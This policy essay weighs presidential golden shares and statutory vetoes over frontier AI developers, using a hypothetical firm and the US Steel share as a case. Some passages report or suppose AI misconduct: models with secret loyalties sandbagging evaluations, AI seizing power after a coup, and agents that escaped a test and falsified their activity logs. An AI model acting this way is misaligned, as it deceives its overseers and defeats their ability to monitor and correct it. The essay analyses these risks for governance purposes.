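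Much of the R Street Institute's article is about ownership. Thierer fears that officials would choose which companies to support and that firms would compete for political favour instead of customers. That objection is stronger against a 50% public stake than against a veto over moving a headquarters. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal is more exposed to it. According to Fortune, Sanders wrote that his bill would let the federal government block decisions that could harm Americans. A president could call almost any answer about a war harmful, so the grounds for using a veto matter as much as the power itself.

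Some supporters of regulation share this worry. In 2023, researchers who favoured licensing the most dangerous models warned that narrow political interests or authoritarian regimes could abuse the power to constrain AI development. They asked which body should hold that power, what checks it would need and how little power would be enough. The same questions apply to a golden share.

### Doubts about the argument

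A president needs much more than a veto to take over a country. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which compares control of computer systems with control of armies, defines a coup strictly, so that AI systems can contribute to one but their coordination alone does not make an event a coup. Davidson replies to a similar doubt on AXRP by pointing out that a plot can succeed without a majority of military systems. If 10% were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% might be enough.

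That reply is about armed force, which a golden share does not supply. Opponents of a veto could better reply that executive coups proceed through many small steps, and that control over model releases could be one of them, as could the capture of a court or an election commission. How much this control would add to the president's power would depend on what the law already allows.

Competition between developers is a more serious obstacle. If Congress, the courts, journalists and the opposition party can all buy good models, a president's advantage may be small. Forethought replies that senior officials or executives could still exploit their positions even if several companies were similarly capable. But it agrees that a single leading project would be much more dangerous. How much competition helps therefore depends on whether the president can interfere with all the developers at once.

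*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing military power between rival forces makes a coup harder, but dividing AI between developers helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. This condition can be stated precisely as a hitting-set problem, where a hitting set is a set that contains at least one member of every group on a list.

Suppose there are three ways to stop a president who is abusing emergency powers, and each needs a public institution and a new AI model:

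- Congress investigates with a model from Larkfield;
- the courts check whether agencies obey their orders with a model from a second developer;
- state governments coordinate their resistance with a model from a third.

Each plan needs one of the three developers, which makes them a hitting set. A president with a veto over all three could obstruct every plan without interfering with Congress, the courts or the states. A veto over only two would leave one plan unobstructed. This invented example overstates the veto's power, since these institutions could go on using models that the developers had already released. But it shows why counting developers is not enough to tell whether competition protects anyone.

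Officials and soldiers may also refuse to cooperate, as they did in South Korea. For now this is the best answer to the whole argument, because armies and ministries still consist mostly of people. It will weaken if governments replace those people with AI. The US government has reportedly already used Anthropic's model Claude in its raid on Venezuela's president and for targeting in Iran, according to Forethought. Assisting an army is very different from replacing one, but developers' decisions about what their models will refuse to do may eventually matter as much as soldiers' willingness to refuse orders. If so, opponents of a veto have a good reason to keep those decisions out of a president's control.

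AI might also serve a ruler badly. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because outsiders can hack AI systems and the systems lack human loyalty and willingness to sacrifice. People who lose their jobs to AI may also turn against the regime. Rulers may therefore not have perfectly obedient machines, but that would do little to protect their subjects. Forethought points out that somebody could stage a coup with AI that only seemed loyal and rule for a while before the AI took power itself.

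*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that AI increases what a government can do but makes its leader dependent on the developers that supply it. That dependence gives developers some influence over a president, and it gives the president a reason to want a veto over them.

A leader could use the fear of a coup as an excuse to stage one. In a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a reader suggested, without endorsing the idea, that a cynical leader might respond to the danger by installing allies to supervise AI developers. Another replied that fearing the other side's power can make people want more of their own. A president could justify a golden share in the same way, as protection against an AI company's chief executive gaining too much power. Forethought would answer that the same safeguards should bind the president.

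This case rests mostly on scenarios and analogies, since nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind. The literature is also small. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the field, only three organisations do most of the work on the subject, and Forethought is one of them. Agreement between papers may therefore reflect a shared starting point more than independent confirmation. The claims about officials and soldiers draw on a long record of real governments, so they have better support than the claims about superhuman strategy.

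More recent proposals focus on how the government uses AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas* argues that companies are poorly placed to police this, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any of the data. A developer can refuse to sign a contract, but if it signs, it may not find out whether the government breaks the terms. The article therefore recommends logs of government AI use, automatic warnings to courts or congressional committees, and limits on how many autonomous weapons one person can command. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Hadshar, mentions another proposal, to give several branches of government access to the best AI systems. That would limit the most dangerous use of a release veto, if the president's veto could not keep a new model from Congress and the courts.

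## The case for a legal power to block releases, without a government share

Some people think that somebody outside a developer must be able to stop a dangerous model, but that a president should not be able to do so at will. They want Congress to pass a law that sets out which risks justify a block, who has to prove them and which court hears the company's objections. The government would hold no share in the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for federal law in June 2026, although OpenAI's would not let the government stop a release.

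### Anthropic's framework

Two days after Anthropic published its proposal, the government used export controls that led the company to withdraw its newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* still accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company objected that the directive did not fit that description.

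In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues for regulating frontier models like aircraft. They would have to pass technical tests, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that failed. He also asks for protection against political favouritism, because he doubts that AI can safely be left entirely to governments or to companies.

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) would apply the rules to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would get access to their best models and unredacted risk reports, and would publish a review. A government agency could act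 if:

- the company had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

Anthropic offers several optional limits on the agency. It might have to ask a court for every remedy and treat equally capable models alike, and it might be barred from acting on its own opinion of a risk. Under that last limit, an official who distrusted a model could act only if the company had broken a procedural rule or someone outside the government had already found the danger.

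The remedies are milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An aviation regulator that finds a dangerous fault can ground the aircraft. The AI agency could seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem, but it could restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the principle that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than companies acting alone. Developers would have to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, for evaluation before public release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer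 could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated copy of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, doubts that an evaluation is really a gate if the evaluator cannot refuse permission. Khan calls such an evaluator "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team is a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Bad findings might embarrass a company, and victims could sue it after a disaster, but neither would prevent the disaster.

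The deadline makes this worse. If CAISI can finish three evaluations in a quarter and developers submit five models, two go on sale without a completed evaluation, and that number grows as developers submit more. Khan would prefer that a missed deadline trigger a time-limited extension. Khan concedes that OpenAI's design has a legitimate aim, which is to keep a single government censor from standing between a company and its release. The blueprint therefore addresses fears of presidential power much better than fears of a catastrophe.

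In July, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that democratic governments should make the critical decisions on frontier safety, "not solely" the developers. He also criticised the "undefined federal process" under which the government was already testing models. The first point is hard to reconcile with a blueprint that leaves every release to the company.

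Members of Congress have considered stronger powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block certain models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

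### Reasons, evidence and a judge

A law that names four dangers makes the government give a reason that other people can check, which a golden share does not, though a president could still give a false one. In June, House members of both parties had to ask the commerce secretary what risk justified the order against Anthropic, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo. The public also could not read the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that advocacy groups were asking for the framework's terms and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it.

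The government would also need evidence. Anthropic argued in June that rival models could find the same software flaws as its own, and a court could have made the government answer that argument. But some dangers are hard to prove. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI has begun to improve itself. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. An agency could be right about a danger and still fail to convince a judge. A president with a golden share could act on a suspicion, which is an advantage when the suspicion is correct.

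A list of dangers can also go out of date. Amodei warns, from experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, that a rigid list of requirements may take up nearly all of a company's compliance work and still miss some of the biggest risks. Anthropic expects the four dangers to change over time, but updating the list would take a new law or a formal rule. A president with a golden share could act on a new danger without either.

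A golden share and a statute also have different effects while a decision is pending. Under a golden share, a model stays unreleased until the president agrees, so the president loses very little by delaying. If an agency has to sue, the company can sell the model until a judge stops it, so the company benefits from delay. Anthropic suggests a compromise for imminent dangers, in which the agency could act at once but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

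A law can also cover every developer, as Anthropic requested in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) after the government lifted its order. Unlike Larkfield's golden share, a law can also apply at times other than release. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), expects reviews at release to be rushed and would rather assess the best models inside each company every quarter or so.

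### One release under each system

Suppose Larkfield AI finishes a model that is much better at biology than its predecessors. The company's founders have also just refused a surveillance contract, and the president is angry with them.

With the golden share, Larkfield asks the White House for written consent. Nobody has to test the model, and the charter sets no deadline. After two months without an answer, Larkfield could go to court, but it would have little to argue because the release was on the list. Then an official mentions the surveillance contract. Larkfield cannot prove that the contract is the reason for the silence, and signing it might well cost less than another two months without a new product.

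Now suppose there is no golden share, and Congress has adopted Anthropic's optional limits but also lets a court stop the model under review. Larkfield gives the model to an independent evaluator, who finds that it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus despite its safeguards. The evaluator publishes the conclusion, the agency sues, and a judge hears both sides. If Larkfield improves the safeguards and the evaluator is satisfied, the case ends. If the evaluator had found no serious danger, the agency would have had no case, however angry the president was.

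The law does much less if the model is dangerous but the president wants it on sale, perhaps to stay ahead of China. An agency that sides with the president can choose not to sue. The golden share fails too, because the president will approve the release. But the law still leaves a published warning that Congress, journalists and Larkfield's customers can read.

### The president's influence over the agency

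Opponents of state control can reply that the president may run the agency anyway. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head sits in the president's cabinet. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House has put the National Security Agency, a Pentagon intelligence agency, in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier AI, while OpenAI would rather leave the job to CAISI's civilian scientists. Brendan Carr's threats against broadcasters show that an official can misuse a power granted by legislation.

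Advocates of a statutory block have a fairly good answer. Carr's commission can ask whether a broadcaster serves the public interest, which could mean nearly anything. An agency that had to prove one of four violations to a judge could make only a much weaker threat, because a company that had followed the rules could ignore it. The president also cannot dismiss federal judges. But judges see only the cases that an agency brings. They could protect Larkfield from an unfair block and still do nothing about a rival that the agency had spared because the rival's founder was a donor.

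A new law would not automatically remove the president's other powers. Anthropic tried to address this in a draft bill that Politico obtained in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who could block a model only if it might cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would also bar other departments from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

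That last clause would have closed the route the government took in June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the bill arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The objection is fair, because the rule would protect a company from a conscientious president as well as a vindictive one. Congress could reduce the problem by letting other departments keep their emergency powers but requiring them to justify each use to the same judge within days.

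State governments could be another check, since their regulators do not answer to the president. OpenAI wants federal law to override state rules on the same risks. Anthropic opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest proposals in its framework. Khan warns that Congress could override California's law, which is already in force, years before CAISI has working tests to replace it.

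### Rules the industry helped to write

The draft bill also strengthened the suspicion that developers ask for rules that suit them. When Amodei's essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The framework's thresholds partly address that charge by exempting small companies, but the October draft raised a different suspicion, that Anthropic wanted weak rules for itself. Evaluators could take payment from the companies they assessed, provided they stayed independent. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, citing unnamed sources from the news outlet Punchbowl, reports that disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate deal on hold. The company objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions,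 though it also pushed for more public disclosure of risks.

Developers could keep shaping the rules after Congress passed a neutral law. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop some of its most important measurements with the companies it will measure, and Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. This would be a form of capture, in which public power is steered to serve the companies it is meant to restrain.

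The same problem is worse with golden shares, because founders could negotiate the terms in private. A bill, by contrast, has to compete with other bills, such as the House's FRONTIER Act, which Hashim considers much stronger than Anthropic's. Critics of a bill can also get a quick response. Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October, and by 20 October the company had promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is only modestly reassuring, because Anthropic had been circulating the draft to lawmakers confidentially and most of the draft's critics saw it because of a leak.

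Khan would let developers contribute their expertise but have CAISI write the final version of its methods itself, publish them and submit them to independent checks. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could also do the evaluations, so that no evaluator depended on a developer's money. This would weaken the objection that a company could influence the evaluators but strengthen the objection that a president could.

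### The disputed facts

Supporters of a golden share, of a statute and of no state veto disagree partly about facts. They disagree about how much of a developer's work a veto reaches, because a company that can train and use a model privately may be able to benefit from it without releasing it. They also disagree about whether a right to refuse turns into a power to direct, as it does when Larkfield signs the surveillance contract. If the executive can already stop releases by other means, a golden share adds less to its power than opponents fear, and a statute won't protect as much as its advocates hope unless it also removes those means. State shareholdings in other countries offer some evidence of what elected leaders do with them. Whom the state would serve is also uncertain, since a government that buys from AI companies, and may come to own part of them, has reasons to protect them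 as well as to restrain them. Finally, a change of government could put the veto in the hands of somebody its supporters would not have chosen, or lead to its removal just when they wanted it.

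## What a veto could stop inside an AI company

A golden share with the usual rights would do very little to restrain a chief executive who misused the company's AI. Those rights cover changes to the company, such as a new owner, a new location or a new charter, and an executive can misuse a model without changing any of them. The government could ask for more rights, some of which would help, but they would also give it more control over the developer's research.

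### Five acts and the usual rights

The head of a frontier developer could misuse its AI in at least five ways: by training a model with a secret loyalty, using an unreleased model for private ends, restricting access to a few insiders, copying the model's weights to a private computer, or weakening the safeguards that limit what people inside the company can do. The table compares these acts with the decisions golden shares usually cover and with Larkfield's unusual right over releases. "No" means the company could act without the government's consent. A right over board appointments lets the government name or approve a director.

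| Act | Sale or merger | Relocation | Charter change | Board appointment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in a secret loyalty | No | No | No | No | Only when the company releases the model |
| Using an unreleased model for private ends | No | No | No | No | Only if outsiders use it |
| Restricting access to insiders | No | No | No | No | No |
| Copying the weights | Only as part of a sale | Only if the main operations move too | No | No | Only if outsiders get the copy |
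| Weakening internal safeguards | No | No | Only if the charter requires them | No | No |

Most of the exceptions are easy to avoid. A chief executive could copy the weights to a private server without selling the company or moving its headquarters. Developers mostly keep their safeguards in internal policies, which they can change without amending the charter. A release veto can even make restricted access worse, because refusing a release leaves the model with the insiders.

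### What developers do with unreleased models

These omissions matter more because Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models that are far more powerful than anything they sell, according to two dozen or more sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, in which case there would be no frontier releases for a government to veto.

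Developers also use their models to build the next ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of its Mythos model, which staff used widely late in its development. Staff reported that an early version made them four times as productive on average.

The internal versions are often less restricted. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request. Internal models may also be able to edit the company's code or start training runs, and an employee with the right permissions can rewrite the models' instructions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that companies often had not switched on their safeguards for internal models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust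 them completely'*). OpenAI has acknowledged deliberately leaving safeguards off for the test that its agents escaped from.

The gap between private and public models may grow. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that a release takes up a developer's time with safeguards, legal work and features its researchers do not need. The income from today's model may also seem small compared with the reward for reaching a much better one first. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

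### Four gaps

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to change the outcome. A golden share provides only the authority to stop certain decisions, which leaves four gaps.

The list of acts that a government can veto may leave out the one it needs to stop. Legislators have had the same trouble. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let the government enforce the rules only against systems that a company released, however dangerous its internal ones were. California and New York do regulate internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither state defines key terms such as "extensively". The drafters of a golden share would have to decide whether 20 researchers trying out a new model had "deployed" it, and which earlier decisions the veto should cover, since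 a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions about a model.

The state may not know about the act. Customers notice a release and newspapers report a merger, but internal use is less visible to outsiders. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". California requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but the summaries are confidential, omit the underlying test data and are not independently checked. Federal officials test models under agreements with the developers, mainly to understand them "before they hit the market", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A chief executive could also deceive the testers. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal model could underperform on purpose to hide its capabilities from outsiders.

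The act may be over before anyone can object. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, even though they had full access and no executive was trying to hide anything from them. Copying a model's weights might take only hours. Later models might inherit a secret loyalty before anyone finds it.

A compulsory delay would help with the last problem. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build the next, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. If every problem took as long to recognise as OpenAI's did, 14 days would be far too short and 60 would be barely enough. One incident cannot establish the right number, but it suggests that the wait should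 last months.

Finally, the government may be unable to enforce an order to stop using a model. A court can prevent a merger by refusing to recognise it, but to stop someone using a model, people have to find every copy, cut off access and check that nobody restores it. Most of those people would work for the company. If AI systems ran the data centre and obeyed the chief executive, there might be hardly anyone left to carry out the order.

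### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board's legal position was about as strong as it could be. A nonprofit controlled the company, investors could not vote the directors out, and four of the six directors supported the decision, all but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

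The employees and the largest investor did not accept Altman's removal. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

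The directors had also lacked information. The board had full legal authority over the company, but Helen Toner, one of the three directors who left, said in 2024 that it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

A government would be harder to defeat than OpenAI's board, because employees cannot overturn a court's judgment by threatening to resign. The board also weakened its position by saying very little about why it fired Altman. More of the staff might have supported it if it had published evidence of serious misconduct. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

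But a government that depended on a developer might back down or never act. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. A president might similarly hesitate to shut down a model the army was using.

The OpenAI employees' threat to resign worked because the company could not function without them. If AI did most of their work, a board could dismiss a chief executive without fearing mass resignations. But the board would need control of the AI systems, and a chief executive who had made those systems personally loyal might ignore the dismissal.

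### A private political campaign

Suppose Larkfield finishes training a model on 1 August that is exceptionally good at political strategy. Larkfield's chief executive wants to defeat several senators who favour stricter AI laws, and the election is on 3 November. On 5 August the chief executive asks for a version of the model with no safeguards and no logs, saying that written records create legal risks. Forethought expects executives to give reasons like this when they demand unmonitored access. The model analyses the senators' records, tests thousands of messages on simulated voters and plans an advertising campaign. A friendly political group pays for the campaign.

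The rights over a sale and a relocation do not apply. The right over the charter does not apply either, because the chief executive may be ignoring the company's stated purpose but is not amending it. A right to approve directors would not help, because the board is not changing and nobody has told the directors about the campaign.

The right over releases comes closest. Larkfield would need the president's consent if the political group's consultants logged in to the model, because people outside the company would then be using it. The chief executive therefore keeps the consultants away from the model and emails them the model's plans. The president's first opportunity to refuse comes in December, a month after the election, when Larkfield asks for consent to a public release. A refusal then would only keep the model inside the company.

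California's reporting rule would probably not reveal the campaign either. It concerns catastrophic risks such as mass deaths, and the summaries go to the state's emergency services office, not to the White House. A president who did find out might welcome the campaign if the senators losing were political opponents.

Election law might do more than a veto. US companies may not give money or services to a candidate's campaign, so the chief executive could be prosecuted for secretly coordinating with one. A prosecutor would also need evidence, perhaps from an employee who had noticed the missing logs, but could demand documents without owning a share in the company. If the company's own campaign stayed independent of every candidate and disclosed its spending, much of it might be legal.

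### Adding more rights

The government could ask for a right of consent over training runs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an independent supervisor should be able to stop training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing. If the president had that power over Larkfield, the government would at least have known about the new model in advance. But Larkfield would have applied to train a general-purpose model, without mentioning senators. The right would also be weak against a secret loyalty, because adding one to an existing model could take far less computing than training a model from scratch.

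The president would gain a great deal of power in return for this limited protection. If the president refuses a release, the public doesn't get the product, but the developer can still learn from it. Refusing a training run stops the research itself. The president could therefore decide which company built the next leading model before anyone knew what it could do.

Requiring consent for internal deployment would be more useful against the chief executive. Larkfield could not have started using the model in August without the president's agreement, which could have limited its use to research and programming. The political campaign would then have broken the terms. But internal models change all the time. According to Kwon and Casper, the EU's rules let developers decide which changes are important enough to require a new assessment. If every change needed the president's consent, officials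 would in effect manage the research department. If only large changes needed it, the chief executive could avoid the requirement by making a series of small ones.

With this right, the president would also learn about every new model before the public, Congress or rival companies did. A president could refuse to let Larkfield's staff use a model and still try to obtain it for the government.

Patel proposes a rule that could give a release veto a similar reach. No developer could use a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. Part of the aim is to prevent a dangerous concentration of power inside the leading company, and the rule would narrow the gap between insiders and everyone else. But if the president could also veto releases, every refusal would stop the developer from using the model to build its successor. The rule would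 work better as a check on private power if the president had no such veto. It would not have covered Larkfield's campaign, because it would not restrict using a model to win an election.

A state-appointed director, such as US Steel now has, could read the board's papers and question executives. The director might discover a general decision to switch off logging, but not an instruction that the chief executive gave privately. With only one vote, the director could not stop anything alone. Directors also owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders, which limits what they may pass on to the government. If a director ignored that duty, the president could learn about Larkfield's finances, its negotiations with other customers and its plans to sue the government.

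Inspection rights would probably catch the most. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking developers who can use their internal models, which uses they prohibit, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. An inspector who asked those questions at Larkfield on 20 August might find a version of the model with one user and no logs. Inspections have already found weaknesses that a developer missed. David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

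Inspectors would still depend on the records. OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs during the 2026 incident, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review such records "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino. A determined chief executive might therefore escape detection. But Forethought suggests that many people who might seize power would try only if it looked easy. A good chance of discovery could deter them.

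Developers have begun to admit outsiders voluntarily. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, though *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Six companies have also agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An inspector with a legal right of entry would be more independent than an auditor the company hires and pays, who is in a weak position to investigate its chief executive.

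That inspector might be less independent of the president. Officials who could examine everything might learn a developer's research methods and security weaknesses, or read what journalists and opposition politicians had asked its public models. Limiting inspections to the developer's internal use of its models and sending the reports to Congress as well as the executive would each reduce this danger. The right to inspect could come from legislation instead of a golden share, as it does for US nuclear regulators, who have inspectors on site at the facilities they oversee.

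### What a veto does stop

A golden share works much better against a sale. Selling a frontier developer takes months, and lawyers, directors and usually shareholders have to approve it. A sale is on the list of decisions the government can veto, the government hears about it in time, and a buyer is unlikely to pay billions of dollars for a company if a court may undo the purchase. A veto could keep a foreign buyer from acquiring the weights, the researchers and the computers together, although existing law lets the president block many foreign takeovers. A veto would add more in a domestic deal. If Larkfield wanted to merge with its closest American rival, a refusal would keep the two companies under separate control.

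A veto over charter changes could also protect a company's public-benefit structure. Suppose Larkfield's charter requires it to consider the public as well as its investors, and the founders want to remove that duty. They have the votes and the board agrees, so only the president's veto could stop them. The veto could also stop them from giving themselves more votes or abolishing a body such as the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board.

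Public officials have already influenced a change of this kind without a golden share. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, examined the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In October, the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring, subject to conditions. Their authority came from charity law, which would not apply in the same way to a developer that had never been part of a charity. A golden share could let a government block such a change at those developers too, but it would protect only the formal structure. OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control in November 2023, but when its board fired Altman, it could not keep him out.

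## The US Steel golden share and how it has been used

The US government's first golden share, in US Steel, is the best American evidence of how a president uses a veto over a company. Within three months, the administration used it to stop a company plan. The commerce secretary called the chief executive and the company dropped the plan. There appears to have been no written refusal.

### The terms

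Nippon Steel completed its takeover of US Steel on 18 June 2025, less than six months after President Biden prohibited it. As one condition of Trump's approval, US Steel agreed to issue one share of Class G preferred stock to the US government, S&P Global reported. The share pays no dividend and carries no claim on the company's value. It gives the government the right to appoint one director and requires its consent for a list of decisions. The table condenses the charter clause reproduced in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*.

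| Decision that needs consent | Time limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter | Except as the security agreement provides |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home abroad | None |
| Cutting, waiving or delaying promised investments | Depends on the company receiving permits quickly |
| Closing, idling or selling Granite City Works | Until 18 June 2027, except for temporary idling or events outside the company's control |
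| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | Until 18 June 2035, with the same exceptions |
| Departing from the government's recommendations on trade actions | None |
| Buying a significant US competitor, or a competitor of its suppliers | None |
| Selling steel at an average price below 85% of a market index over six months | None |
| Taking direct financial help from the Japanese government | Except commercial loans from state lenders and research money spent in Japan |
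| Cutting employees' base pay | Until 18 June 2030 |
| Making major changes to its US sourcing of steel and raw materials | Except changes meant to benefit the company |

Anything on the list that US Steel does without consent is void from the start.

The list covers much more than plant closures. The price floor stops US Steel from undercutting its competitors for long, which protects other steelmakers at the expense of their customers. The trade clause goes further than a veto because it lets officials tell the company what to do. US Steel may not "fail to follow" official recommendations on trade actions, which usually means complaints about unfairly cheap imports. The sourcing clause is much weaker, since companies rarely switch suppliers at a loss.

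The charter's list also has some gaps. It has no separate item for moving production or jobs out of the United States, although the companies' own summary of the share, quoted by Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025) in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, includes a veto over such moves. That right may depend on the security agreement, which the government and the companies have not published in full. The list also does not mention a sale of US Steel by Nippon. Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his ‘golden share’?*, had expected the government to control any such sale.

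Nippon promised to invest $10.8 billion by 2028. Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) lists $3.1 billion for Gary Works in Indiana, $3 billion for Big River in Arkansas and $2.4 billion for Mon Valley in Pennsylvania. The rest goes to mines in Minnesota, a plant in Alabama and a new mill. Granite City, in Illinois, gets nothing and has the shortest protection against closure, which suggests that Nippon did not see much of a future for it.

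Nippon wanted the government's powers to end after three or four years, according to The Daily Upside, but officials insisted on a perpetual share. Hult quotes Nippon's chairman, Eiji Hashimoto, as saying publicly that the golden share had been the company's idea and that "we won't be constrained in pursuing anything we do". Trump said that the share gave him "total control". Both men were exaggerating, since the share did constrain Nippon within the next few months and the charter gives Trump less than total control.

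### Whose consent

Trump can give or withhold consent, himself or through someone he designates, only while he is president. "At any other time" US Steel needs "the written consent of the CMAs", the Treasury and Commerce departments, which monitor the agreement. The charter gives no role to later presidents.

The White House describes the arrangement differently. It said the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is", according to the Associated Press's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have*. Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* reports that an official also told CNBC that future presidents could choose someone to hold the share or take over the veto themselves. If these accounts ever conflicted with the charter, a court would probably follow the charter, because a press statement cannot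 amend it.

Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who used to serve on CFIUS, told CNBC that the distinction is arguably just for appearances, since both departments work for the president. His argument is strong, because a president who can dismiss the two secretaries can usually get their signatures. But while Trump needs only his own signature, a later president who wanted to misuse the veto would have to involve two departments, and a secretary who objected could resign and explain why.

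Trump seems to have had doubts about giving a president such power. "Now I'm a little concerned, whoever the president might be," he told reporters while describing how much control the share would give its holder. The president of the United Steelworkers, the union at US Steel, was more concerned that Trump himself had assumed "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

### Granite City

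Granite City Works, near St Louis, makes rolls of sheet steel for builders, carmakers and other manufacturers. It was already in decline when Nippon bought it. US Steel had idled one of the plant's two blast furnaces in 2019 and the other in 2023, and since then the plant had only processed steel slabs from elsewhere.

In early September 2025, US Steel told the about 800 workers at its Granite City plant that processing there would also stop, in November. The company wanted to concentrate on Mon Valley and Gary. It promised that none of the workers would lose their jobs or take a pay cut, and The Japan Times (2025) reported that the company would keep the plant in working order.

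This plan may not have needed Trump's consent. The charter forbids US Steel to idle Granite City before June 2027 but allows a "Temporary Idling", and the company could have argued that a plant with a full staff and working machines was at most temporarily idle. The union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments. US Steel replied that it was fully complying with the security agreement.

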